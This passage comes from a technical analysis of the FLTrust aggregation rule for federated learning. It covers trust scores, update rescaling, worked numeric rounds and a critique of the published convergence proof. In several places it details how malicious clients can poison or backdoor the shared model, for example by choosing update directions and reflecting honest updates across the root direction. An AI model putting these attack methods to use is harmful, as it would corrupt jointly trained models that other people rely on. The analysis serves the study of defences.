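Such low values occur in practice. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the average cosine between different clients' updates on several tasks. Under FedAvg, it fell close to zero after a few rounds. With single-step updates it generally stayed higher, although on a dataset of handwritten characters it fell almost as low by round 1,500. The 2023 experimental study found that update directions under FedAvg were nearly identical with IID data and less similar with non-IID data, so agreement among honest clients seems to depend heavily on the data and the training settings. Neither paper compared clients with a root update, but similar results are likely because the server computes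 its update just as a client does.

Low scores do no harm if every client's score is low, but they are dangerous if an attacker scores higher than the honest clients. If each honest client scores 0.01, an attacker that sends an update 60° from the root update scores 0.5 and gets as much weight as 50 honest clients. The part of its update perpendicular to the root update can point in any perpendicular direction the attacker chooses. The attacker needs a good estimate of the root update to do this, which an attacker with full knowledge has.

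### Late in training

As a model converges, the shared part of the updates shrinks, because little remains to improve. The noise from small batches may not shrink as fast. Che and colleagues argue that defences based on the geometry of updates, including FLTrust, therefore fail late in training. They model honest updates at this stage as random vectors that average zero, and conclude that an honest client and a careful attacker each have about an even chance of a negative cosine. *MUDGUARD* (2022) also describes cosine similarity as unsuitable once the model converges, because even honest clients' updates then point in different directions.

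Che and colleagues apply their argument to the cosine with the average of all the clients' updates, but it fits the root update better. The average includes each client's own update, which raises that client's cosine. If ten clients send independent noise of equal length, each has a cosine of about 0.3 with the average, and in high dimension these cosines are almost never negative. The root update contains nothing from the clients, so its cosine with pure noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. The small size of late updates, which Che and colleagues also emphasise, is not itself a problem for the score, because the cosine does not depend on length.

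If the argument holds, attackers who make up 20% of clients would get about 20% of the weight late in training, and only the rescaling would still limit their influence. An untargeted attack would probably make the score effective again, because once it pushed the model away from good parameters, the honest updates and the root update would again be correcting a shared error. A backdoor may not prompt this correction, because the root dataset contains no examples with the trigger.

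The experimental evidence is less clear. Che and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which relabelled dogs as cats. Over rounds 21 to 50, the attack success rate averaged 50.8% under FLTrust and 47.1% under FedAvg. FLTrust also did worse than FedAvg on medical images (10.5% against 9.5%) and on images of industrial surface defects (58.9% against 40.8%).

FLTrust gave no protection in these tests, but late training may not be the reason. A client that mislabels one class out of ten still trains correctly on the rest, so its update could receive a high trust score at any stage of training. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the Scaling attack still failed after 2,000 rounds.

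### When every score is zero

If no client has a positive cosine, the server must divide zero by zero. The published algorithm has no rule for this case. Most numerical software would return an invalid value, which would then spread to every parameter of the model.

A round in which every client scores zero should be very rare with many clients and a representative root dataset. It is more likely when the federation is small or the server selects only a few clients per round. If ten clients sent pure noise, all of them would score zero in about one round in 1,024, or about twice in 2,000 rounds. An attacker that controlled every selected client could also deliberately cause such a round by sending updates that point away from the root update.

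When every trust score in a round is zero, Perifanis and Pavlidis's implementation applies the root update itself, although none of their runs needed this rule. *Secure-CHG*, which weights clients differently, leaves the model unchanged when all the weights are zero. Applying the root update seems the better choice for FLTrust, because the server would still learn from its own clean data in these rounds. If the server skipped them, an attacker who controlled every selected client could halt training. Neither rule applies when the scores add up to a tiny positive number. To cover that case, the operator would have to set a minimum for the sum, which the original method does not have.

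## Rescaling updates and taking the weighted average

The trust score depends only on an update's direction. A malicious client that multiplies its update by 100 keeps the same score, and in an ordinary weighted average its update would have 100 times the effect. FLTrust therefore gives every client's update the length of the root update before averaging:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

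If the root update has length 5 and a client sends (30, 40), which has length 50, the server divides it by ten and uses (3, 4). If the client sends (0.3, 0.4), the server multiplies it by ten and also gets (3, 4). The server then averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{i} TS_i\, \bar{g}_i}{\sum_{j} TS_j}$$

This is the complete aggregation rule. A full round of the algorithm that Cao and colleagues published runs as follows.

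1. The server selects some or all of the clients and sends them the global model $w$.
2. Each selected client takes $R_l$ training steps on its own data and returns its update $g_i$.
3. The server takes the same number of steps on the root dataset, starting from the same $w$, and obtains the root update $g_0$.
4. The server computes each client's trust score $TS_i$ from the directions of $g_i$ and $g_0$.
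5. The server rescales each $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$.
6. It averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights, which gives $g$.
7. It sets the global model to $w + \alpha g$.

The first round starts from random parameters, and the server repeats the procedure for a fixed number of rounds.

### A round with four clients

Suppose a model has two parameters, the root update is (1, 0), and two of the four clients are malicious.

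| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | 53% |
| Honest | (1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) | 40% |
| Malicious | (−10, 0) | 10 | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0% |
| Malicious | (5, 49.75) | 50 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.995) | 7% |

The scores add up to 1.5, so the combined update is

$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\,-0.8) + 0.1\,(0.1,\,0.995)}{1.5} \approx (0.67,\, 0.07)$$

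A plain average of the four original updates is about (−0.75, 12.19), which would move the model slightly backwards and more than 12 root lengths sideways. With only the two honest clients, FLTrust would have produced (0.71, 0), so the attackers changed its result very little.

This example needs both parts of the rule. With trust scores but no rescaling, the result is about (1.24, 3.00), because the last client's update is so long that it dominates with only 7% of the weight. With rescaling but equal weights, the result is about (0.13, 0.20), because the update that points backwards cancels much of the honest clients' progress.

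### How far one round can move the model

The combined update can never be longer than the root update. The weights add up to 1 and every rescaled update has length $\lVert g_0 \rVert$, so by the triangle inequality

$$\lVert g \rVert \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{TS_i}{\sum_j TS_j}\, \lVert \bar{g}_i \rVert \;=\; \lVert g_0 \rVert$$

This holds however many clients are malicious and whatever they send, provided at least one score is positive. The combined update reaches the full length only if all updates with positive scores point in the same direction.

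The limit can change from round to round. If an attack damages the model, the loss on the root dataset rises and the next root updates will probably be longer, which lets both honest and malicious clients move the model further.

It is also possible to calculate how far the model moves in the root direction. A rescaled update with a positive score has length $\lVert g_0 \rVert$ and makes an angle with the root update whose cosine is $TS_i$, so it reaches $TS_i \lVert g_0 \rVert$ in that direction. Its weight is $TS_i / \sum_j TS_j$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the clients gives the progress $p$ as a fraction of the root update's length:

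$$p = \frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

In the worked round, $p$ is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.01)/1.5, or about 0.67. If every client has the same score, $p$ equals that score.

Since $p$ is positive whenever any score is positive, malicious clients cannot make the model move against the root direction. They can slow it down by sending updates with low positive scores, which add more to the denominator than to the numerator. Suppose $h$ of the $n$ clients are honest and each has a score of $c$. Minimising $p$ over the malicious clients' scores gives

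$$p_{\min} = \frac{2c}{1 + \sqrt{n/h}}$$

If honest clients have scores of 0.4, malicious clients can reduce progress in the root direction from 0.40 to, at most, 0.38 when they make up 20% of clients, 0.31 when they make up 60%, and 0.19 when they make up 90%.

Sideways movement is the larger danger. In the 90% case, the malicious clients hold 68% of the weight and can push the model at right angles to the root update by about 0.68 times that update's length, more than three times as far as the model moves forward. They can repeat the push every round, and its effect can accumulate if the change doesn't show up on the server's examples.

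A value of 0.4 for $p$ does not necessarily mean that FLTrust learns at less than half the normal speed when there is no attack. If each update is again a shared part plus independent noise, averaging many rescaled updates cancels most of the noise and leaves the shared part at its original length, as FedAvg does. The root update contains its own noise, so the average lies at an angle to it, and $p$ understates the useful movement. This fits an experiment by Cao and colleagues on MNIST with $q = 0.5$, in which the training error fell as fast under FLTrust, with or without an attack, as under FedAvg without one.

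When updates are nearly perpendicular, the combined update is short under either rule. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* reports that the average is then close to zero, so the model makes little progress per round. The paper proposes rescaling the average to a fixed length. FLTrust rescales the updates before averaging, so it does not correct for the short average.

### Why the server lengthens short updates

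The server shortens long updates, which is an obvious precaution, but it also lengthens short ones. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the relative influence of malicious clients.

A better argument for lengthening short updates is that an attacker can choose its update's length, while an honest client's update has whatever length its training produces. If the server only shortened updates, an attacker would send one at least as long as the root update to keep the maximum influence. Lengthening short updates does not increase that attacker's influence. In the worked round, if the first honest client sends (0.08, 0.06) instead of (0.8, 0.6), FLTrust still produces (0.67, 0.07), but a server that only shortens updates gets about (0.29, −0.22).

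A similar argument appears in research on privacy, where the system adds random noise to the updates. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) compares clipping, which only shortens updates above a threshold, with giving every update the same length. Under clipping, the noise can become far larger than the updates as they shrink below the threshold. Malicious updates at the threshold length could outweigh honest ones in the same way. The problem should be milder in FLTrust, because the root update sets the maximum length and tends to shrink along with the honest updates.

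Lengthening short updates can also magnify noise. If the global model already fits a client's data well, the client's update may be short and consist mostly of noise. The trust score offers some protection, since noise has a cosine near zero with the root update. An update of exactly zero has no direction, so it cannot be rescaled, and the published algorithm has no rule for this case. An implementation should discard such updates, or a malicious client could try to corrupt the model by sending all zeros.

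On MNIST, with $q = 0.5$ and 20% of clients malicious, Cao and colleagues tested the effects of shortening long updates and lengthening short ones. The FLTrust-NoNorm variant does neither, and FLTrust-ParNorm only shortens long updates.

| Error | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
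| FLTrust-ParNorm | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| FLTrust-NoNorm | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Without rescaling, the Scaling attack ruins the model's ordinary accuracy. The attacker probably did not want this, since a backdoor is meant to leave that accuracy intact, and the attack success rate was only 0.08. In this experiment, each malicious client multiplies its update by 100, the number of clients, and these large steps most likely made training unstable.

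Rescaling can matter against attacks other than the Scaling attack, even though NoNorm does almost as well as FLTrust in the other columns. The adaptive attack was built for the full rule, so its updates already have the length of the root update and removing the rescaling changes nothing. An attacker who knew that the server did not rescale could multiply the same updates by 100.

The evidence for lengthening is much weaker. ParNorm's error is 0.01 higher in four columns and the same in the other two. The figures are rounded to two decimal places, so a gap of 0.01 could be from almost zero to almost 0.02, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The pattern also doesn't fit Cao and colleagues' explanation. If lengthening worked by reducing malicious clients' influence, the gap should widen under attack, but it is 0.01 with no attack and disappears under the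 Trim and adaptive attacks. ParNorm may instead have learned a little more slowly because its steps were shorter. The case for lengthening therefore rests mainly on the argument about what an attacker could do.

Some evidence suggests that giving updates equal lengths also helps against attackers who do not exaggerate theirs. When 30% of clients trained on images with a backdoor trigger, Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust reduced the malicious clients' weight from 34.3% to 18.2%, while the attack success rate fell much more, from 21.9% to 1.8%. They infer that the rescaling contributed. It may have, but the success rate also fell faster than the weight under FedAvg, where malicious clients with 9.8% of the weight had a success rate of only 0.7%. An experiment that removed the rescaling but kept the trust scores would separate the two effects.

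### What the server loses by ignoring length and dataset size

Unlike FedAvg, FLTrust does not weight clients by how many examples they hold. Suppose one hospital has 9,100 examples and nine others have 100 each. FedAvg gives the large hospital 91% of the weight, while FLTrust gives it 10% if all ten have the same trust score. Ignoring dataset size has a security benefit, because a server usually has to rely on the size each client reports, and an attacker could exaggerate it. The drawback is that the server may make poor use of its largest source of data.

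A large client can regain some influence if it uses its extra data to compute a less noisy update, which would tend to raise its trust score. Clients could not do this in Cao and colleagues' experiments because they all used the same batch size. The datasets also hardly test large clients' loss of influence. Even in the smartphone sensor data, where client sizes differ naturally, they range only from 281 to 409 examples.

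Perifanis and Pavlidis found that replacing FedAvg with FLTrust caused no measurable loss of accuracy when no client was malicious. Final accuracy was between 97.6% and 97.7% with both rules. But the model had already reached 97.66% before federated training began, so there was little accuracy left to gain or lose.

An honest client usually sends a longer update when the model performs poorly on its data. Under FedAvg, longer updates have more effect, which helps the model improve where it is weakest. FLTrust rescales all updates to the same length, so a client with unusual data can lose influence this way as well as through a low trust score.

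### The root update sets the pace

Because the server rescales every client update to the length of the root update, its few examples determine how fast the model learns from the clients. If the global model already fits those examples, the root update will be short, and the server will shorten the clients' updates to match, even if they could still improve the model a lot.

*Federated Learning with Server Learning* (2022) describes a different method, in which the server's own training contributes directly to the model. It warns that a server can easily overfit a small dataset, after which its gradient is too small to improve the model much. If this happened in FLTrust, the clients' contributions would shrink as well.

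The risk is probably greatest late in training. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) argues that the server's gradient roughly follows the honest clients' overall gradient while the model is far from an optimum, as long as their data are similar. Xie and colleagues had to assume in their proof for *Zeno++*, an earlier method that also rescales to the server's gradient, that this gradient never falls below some minimum length. They suggest adding examples to any batch that gives a gradient of zero, but that would not help if the model fits the server's entire root dataset.

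FLTrust is partly protected against overfitting to the root dataset because the server starts each round from the global model and never adds its own update to it. The global model therefore does not train directly on the root examples, although the trust scores give more weight to client updates that fit them. Overfitting did not appear on MNIST, where FLTrust with a root dataset of 100 examples converged as fast as FedAvg.

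Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments come closer to the worrying case. They drew their root dataset from the same collection they had already used to fine-tune the model, and gave the clients images that were difficult for the model to classify. In one test, all ten clients relabelled circles as donuts. The model misclassified more than half of the circles by round 6 under FedAvg and by round 9 under FLTrust. There were no honest clients to receive higher trust scores, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the delay to the limit on update length. If they are right, the model might also take a few more rounds to learn something correct that all the clients agreed on.

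Unequal numbers of training steps would cause a similar slowdown, which the server avoids by taking as many steps as a client. If everyone instead trained for one pass over their data in batches of 32, a server with 100 examples would take 4 steps and a client with 600 would take 19. The root update would then usually be much shorter than the honest updates. An operator could raise the global learning rate $\alpha$ to compensate for short root updates, but this would proportionally increase how far malicious clients can move the model.

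### Computing cost

Only the server does extra work under FLTrust, and Cao and colleagues call that work negligible for a powerful server.

For $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, scoring, rescaling and averaging take time proportional to $nd$, as a plain average does. With 100 clients and a model of 1.66 million parameters, this is roughly a billion simple operations per round, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second or less. Krum's running time grows with $n^2 d$ because it compares every pair of clients. Zhang and colleagues timed 17 defences while training a small network on MNIST and list FLTrust among the effective ones with relatively low running times. The slowest, a backdoor filter called DeepSight, took 1.71 million times as long as plain averaging.

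Perifanis and Pavlidis measured a 6.4% increase in the time for 50 rounds with ten clients, from 11.57 to 12.31 seconds. They trained only the last layer of the network, which has 12,810 parameters, and used a root dataset of 1,000 images. The average client had 1,231 images, so the server's training added about 8% to the total training, roughly in line with the measured increase.

These times include the simulated clients' training, which ran on the same machine. In a real system, the clients train on their own devices, and the server can compute the root update while it waits for them. It can then score and rescale each update as it arrives, add it to a running total and discard it, so the server doesn't need to hold all the updates in memory at once.

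## What the convergence theorem establishes

Cao and colleagues support FLTrust with a convergence theorem meant to limit how far the global model can end up from the best possible one. They state it "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". No such guarantee is possible for a server that sees only the clients' updates, so it must depend on the root dataset. The published proof does not show that the root dataset provides this guarantee, because the proof's bound on the distance to the best model grows in every round, whatever learning rate the server uses.

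### Why the server needs outside information

Suppose ten clients each report a number, and the server wants the average of the honest reports. Five report values near 0 and five report values near 10, and either group could be the honest one. No rule can guarantee an answer within 4 of the honest average, because no number is within 4 of both 0 and 10. Studying the reports more closely doesn't help if the malicious group copies every other feature of an honest group. In federated learning, malicious clients can do this by training properly on different data.

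*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves that, in general, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a fixed accuracy if up to half of the participants may be faulty. The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same information but the right answers differ. The server can't resolve this by siding with the larger group when malicious clients may be in the majority. For example, if up to six of ten clients may be malicious, a group of six could be all honest or all malicious.

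When honest clients' data differ, even a malicious minority does some damage that rules without trusted data cannot avoid. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) cite a lower bound on this damage in *Fixing by Mixing*. The gradient would be zero at the best model, but with $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, its squared length at the final model can be as large as a constant times $(f/n)\,G^2$, where $G^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

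*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes two ways around the problem. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm uses a small set of verified examples to choose among the answers. The number of verified examples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

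The verified data can therefore be much less precise than the final answer. In the example with ten clients, a server whose own estimate is 2, give or take 3, can tell that the group near 0 is honest and use that group's average, which may be far more precise than its own estimate. In the best case for a root dataset, the server uses a few clean examples to identify the honest clients and gets its accuracy from their much larger datasets.

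### The theorem and its premises

Let $F(w)$ be the expected loss of model $w$ on new data, and $w^*$ the model that minimises it. The theorem assumes the following.

- $F$ is $\mu$-strongly convex and its gradient is $L$-Lipschitz. Roughly, $F$ is shaped like a bowl whose curvature in every direction lies between $\mu$ and $L$, so $\mu$ is at most $L$.
- Sampling noise in the gradients has light tails. The constants $\sigma_1$ and $\gamma_1$ describe the noise at $w^*$, while $\sigma_2$ and $\gamma_2$ describe how it changes with distance from $w^*$.
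- The root dataset and all the clients' datasets are independent samples from one distribution.
- The server and the clients each take one local step, with a local learning rate of 1. The global learning rate $\alpha$ then controls the whole step.

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model $w^t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\, \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

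where

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right)$$

The terms $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure the error of the root dataset's gradient:

$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2K_1}{|D_0|}}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \sigma_2 \sqrt{\frac{2K_2}{|D_0|}}$$

with

$$K_1 = \log\frac{3}{\delta} + d\log 6, \qquad K_2 = \log\frac{6r\,\sigma_2^2\sqrt{|D_0|}}{\delta\,\sigma_1\gamma_2} + d\log\frac{18L_2\sqrt{|D_0|}}{\sigma_2\sqrt{d}}$$

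Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples. $L_2$ is the larger of $L$ and a similar constant for the loss on sampled data, and $r$ is a number such that every allowed model lies within $r\sqrt{d}$ of $w^*$.

If $|1-\rho|$ were less than 1, the first term of the bound would shrink towards zero and the model would end up within $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$ of the best one, which is the limit Cao and colleagues state.

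The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, though common in this literature. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022) make similar assumptions for a related method, AFLGuard, and acknowledge that regression can satisfy them but neural networks may not. The theorem also assumes a single data distribution, which excludes the non-IID data on which FLTrust did well in experiments.

The bound also doesn't include the number of clients, the share that are malicious, or the size of the clients' datasets, because the proof never assumes that any client is honest. The bound would apply even if every client were malicious. So even a correct proof of it could not show that FLTrust learns anything from its clients that the server couldn't learn from the root dataset.

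### Lemma 1 loses the direction of the update

In the proof, $g_0$ is the gradient on the root dataset, $g$ is FLTrust's combined gradient, and the server moves the model by $-\alpha g$. Cao and colleagues split the distance to $w^*$ after a round into two parts:

$$\lVert w - \alpha g - w^* \rVert \le \lVert w - w^* - \alpha\nabla F(w) \rVert + \alpha\, \lVert g - \nabla F(w) \rVert$$

The first part is the distance that would remain after a step along the true gradient. The second is the extra distance that could result from using $g$ instead. Lemma 1 limits the second part:

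$$\lVert g - \nabla F(w) \rVert \le 3\, \lVert g_0 - \nabla F(w) \rVert + 2\, \lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert$$

To prove the lemma, FLTrust first bounds $\lVert g - g_0 \rVert$. Every client gradient with a positive trust score is within 90° of $g_0$, so $\lVert g - g_0 \rVert$ is smaller than $\lVert g + g_0 \rVert$. By the triangle inequality, $\lVert g + g_0 \rVert$ is at most $\lVert g \rVert + \lVert g_0 \rVert$, which the paper bounds by $2\lVert g_0 \rVert$.

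Each step is valid, but the change of sign is unnecessary. The triangle inequality gives the same bound of $2\lVert g_0 \rVert$ on the original difference using only the fact that $\lVert g \rVert \le \lVert g_0 \rVert$, so the result does not depend on the trust scores.

Lemma 1 therefore also holds for an update in exactly the wrong direction. Suppose the root gradient is perfect, so that $g_0 = \nabla F(w)$, and the combined gradient is $g = -g_0$. Both sides of the lemma then equal $2\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert$, but a server that followed this $g$ would step in the direction that increases the loss. Since the proof uses FLTrust's aggregation rule only in Lemma 1, it would apply equally to a method that always stepped in that direction.

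### Why the bound grows in every round

Lemma 2 bounds the first part of the distance. With the learning rate set to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, a step along the true gradient multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by at most $\sqrt{1-\mu^2/(4L^2)}$, which is slightly less than 1. Lemma 1 adds $2\alpha \lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert$, which is at most $2\alpha L = \mu/L$ times the distance.

Writing $x$ for $\mu/L$, which lies between 0 and 1, the proof's growth factor per round is

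$$1-\rho \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{x^2}{4}} + x$$

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least the number itself, so the right side is at least $1 + x - x^2/4$. This exceeds 1 for every possible $x$.

| $\mu/L$ | Factor for a step along the true gradient | Added by Lemma 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99999 | 0.01 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.968 | 0.5 | 1.468 |
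| 1 | 0.866 | 1 | 1.866 |

These totals leave out the term $24\alpha\Delta_2$, which would only increase them. At $\mu/L = 0.1$, the bound after 100 rounds is more than 12,000 times the starting distance. The condition $|1-\rho| < 1$ never holds, so the stated limit does not apply.

The printed inequality also fails at $t = 0$. Since $\rho$ is negative, so is $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$, and the starting distance would have to be smaller than itself. The formula comes from summing a geometric series that converges only if the factor is below 1.

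A different learning rate does not help. By the triangle inequality, a step along the true gradient leaves a distance of at least $\lVert w - w^* \rVert - \alpha\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert$. Adding the $2\alpha\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert$ from Lemma 1 gives at least

$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert + \alpha\, \lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert$$

This is more than the distance at the start of the round, for any positive $\alpha$ and any version of Lemma 2, however sharp.

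Making full use of the positive cosines would tighten Lemma 1, but not enough to fix the theorem. Two vectors of equal length that are less than 90° apart differ by less than $\sqrt{2}$ times that length, so the 2 in the lemma could become $\sqrt{2}$. The bound would still grow, because any constant above 1 is too large to prevent growth.

In fact, no proof could establish convergence for an arbitrary number of malicious clients at a fixed learning rate. Take the simplest strongly convex loss, $F(w) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ with two or more parameters, and give the server a perfect root update. Here $\mu = L = 1$ and the best model is $w^* = 0$. If all the clients are malicious and send the same update, at an angle to the root update whose cosine is $c$, one round multiplies the squared distance to the best model by

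$$1 - 2\alpha c + \alpha^2$$

The distance grows whenever $c$ is positive but less than $\alpha/2$. With the theorem's learning rate of $\alpha = 1/2$ and a cosine of 0.1, the distance is about 1,000 times as large after 100 rounds. If the learning rate is smaller, the attackers only need to choose a smaller cosine.

Much of the rest of the proof comes from Chen, Su and Xu's *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), which uses the same learning rate. Their server divides the gradients into batches, averages each batch and takes the geometric median of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. They prove that this median stays close enough to the true gradient for the model to converge, but their guarantee requires an honest majority. FLTrust's proof replaces their bound on the median's error with Lemma 1, which permits an error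 twice as long as the gradient itself.

There does not seem to be a published correction or critique of the theorem. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) adapts the proof to clients with different data and keeps the learning rate of $\mu/(2L^2)$.

Three of the people behind FLTrust later proved a bound of the same form for AFLGuard. AFLGuard applies Cao and Lai's distance test, so an accepted update differs from the server's by at most $\lambda$ times the length of the server's update. This adjustable $\lambda$ replaces the fixed 2 in FLTrust's proof. Leaving out the error of the clean data, this bound can shrink, but only if $\lambda$ is less than $\mu/L$. In the AFLGuard paper's example of linear regression, $\mu = L = 1$, so any $\lambda$ below 1 is enough. On a problem with $\mu/L = 0.01$, the server would have to reject every update that differed from its own by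 more than 1%, which would probably exclude most honest clients.

### How much clean data the proof would need

The error terms would be a serious problem even if Lemma 1 were repaired. Both grow roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, the square root of the number of parameters per root example. For a model with 100,000 parameters and 100 root examples, $\Delta_1$ is about 60 times the noise constant $\sigma_1$. The proof assumes that the server computes its gradient on the whole root dataset, but most of the experiments use a batch of 32, for which the same formula gives 106 times $\sigma_1$.

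One of the lemmas requires that $\Delta_1 \le \sigma_1^2/\gamma_1$, a condition the theorem omits. Fang, Liu and colleagues work out the corresponding constants for linear regression and find that $\sigma_1$ and $\gamma_1$ both equal $\sqrt{2}$. With these values, the condition requires about 3.6 root examples per parameter, or 360,000 for a model with 100,000 parameters.

The other error term is even more demanding. The proof relies on $\Delta_2$ being at least $\sigma_2\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, and $\sigma_2 = \sqrt{8}$ in the same regression example. Even without the $2\alpha L$ from Lemma 1, the factor would fall below 1 only with more than 60,000 root examples per parameter.

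FLTrust worked on MNIST with 100 examples, so these figures reflect a loose proof more than a real need for data. But they mean the theorem cannot explain why 100 examples were enough.

### What the rule does guarantee

The rule's two guarantees, derived earlier, still hold for any number of malicious clients. The rule limits the combined update's length and, if any trust score is positive, ensures some movement in the root direction.

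Together these can guarantee progress, but only if that movement does not become too small. Let $p$ again be the movement as a fraction of the root update's length. If the root update is exact, a standard inequality for smooth functions shows that the loss falls in any round where

$$\alpha < \frac{2p}{L}$$

If $p$ never drops below some minimum $p_0$ and the server uses $\alpha = p_0/L$, each round multiplies the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by at most $1 - p_0^2\,\mu/L$. At $\mu/L = 0.1$, this guarantees that the gap halves within about 43 rounds if $p_0$ is 0.4, and within about 190 rounds if $p_0$ is 0.19. Malicious clients can force $p$ as low as 0.19, but no lower, when they make up 90% of clients and every honest client scores 0.4.

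FLTrust has no such minimum of its own. It depends on how many clients are honest and how well their updates agree with the root update, neither of which the server can enforce. Both guarantees hold in every round of the example where the model moves steadily away from the optimum.

The root update is also not exact in practice. If the server uses its whole root dataset, the same calculation applies to the loss on those examples, provided this loss is smooth and strongly convex. The guarantee then concerns the server's data, and the model could fit the clients' data much less well.

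### Guarantees for a malicious majority

Other researchers have proved convergence with any proportion of malicious clients by adding assumptions or changing the rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* that FLTrust and similar methods lack guarantees when clients' data differ, particularly for non-convex models such as neural networks. Like FLTrust, their method, BR-DRAG, rescales each update to the length of the root update, but it then pulls the update towards the root direction instead of giving it less weight. They prove convergence for non-convex losses and non-IID data.

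BR-DRAG's guarantee depends on conditions that a server would struggle to check. The lengths of honest updates must stay within fixed proportions of the root update's length. The strength of the pull must also suit the share of malicious clients and their average cosine with the root update, which the server cannot calculate without knowing which clients are malicious. In the first of the theorem's two cases, a suitable strength exists only if that average is not positive. Attackers could avoid this case by sending updates that partly align with the root update. The second case allows some positive averages but adds a condition on the same unknown quantities.

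Zhao and Wan (2023) give a more informative result in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. They treat each round as semi-verified mean estimation, in which the server estimates the average honest gradient from many untrusted gradients and a few clean examples.

Their server looks for directions in which the received gradients vary unusually widely. While there are too many of these, it removes gradients that lie far out along them and checks again. Once only a few such directions remain, it estimates the average gradient from the clean data in those directions and from the remaining clients' gradients in all the others. This needs little clean data, because a few examples can give a good estimate in a few directions even when the model has many parameters.

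Suppose at least a share $a$ of the gradients is honest, and the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in any direction. Then the error of the estimated average is, up to a constant, at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{a}} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\sigma}{a}$$

The first rate applies if the honest gradients are a random sample, and the second if the attacker can inspect all the gradients before choosing which to replace. With 10% of clients honest, the rates are about $3.2\sigma$ and $10\sigma$. Zhao and Wan also prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor when the clean dataset is small.

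Neither rate increases with the number of parameters, and in principle a single clean example is enough. That example alone could have an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is $316\sigma$ for 100,000 parameters. Over a whole training run, with $n$ examples per client, the error of the final model under the first assumption is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{a}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{|D_0|}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

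Zhao and Wan report that the error in earlier guarantees for methods that use clean server data, including *Zeno* and *Zeno++*, grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. FLTrust's theorem has the same dependence.

This result also assumes a strongly convex loss and IID data, and it needs at least on the order of $d/a$ clients. With $d$ = 100,000 parameters and a fraction $a$ = 10% of clients honest, that is around a million. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no good bound when parameters far outnumber clients, which is the usual situation with neural networks. Optimal rates for semi-verified learning in general were still an open question, according to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025).

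The most important assumption for FLTrust is that the attacker does not know the clean data. Zhao and Wan show why this assumption is needed. If the clean examples have an average of 3 and the honest gradients are near 1, attackers who control half the clients can send values near 5. Both groups are then equally far from 3, and the server can do no better than keep its estimate of 3. The clean data may be hard to keep secret over a long training run, because the server sends clients every new global model, and each one depends partly on that data.

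The full-knowledge attacker that Cao and colleagues consider knows the root update and could use a version of this attack on FLTrust. Each malicious client would send one honest client's update reflected across the root direction. If the root update is (1, 0) and an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), its malicious counterpart sends (0.8, −0.6). Both get a trust score of 0.8, and their average is (0.8, 0). If half the clients are malicious, they can cancel the entire component of the honest updates that is perpendicular to the root update.

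The server would then be training on its root dataset alone, in somewhat shorter steps. Training that way gave an error of 0.21 on MNIST, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust without an attack. FLTrust can do much better against attackers who don't find the mirror image, so the number of malicious clients it tolerates in experiments depends heavily on the attack.

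## Experiments with many malicious clients

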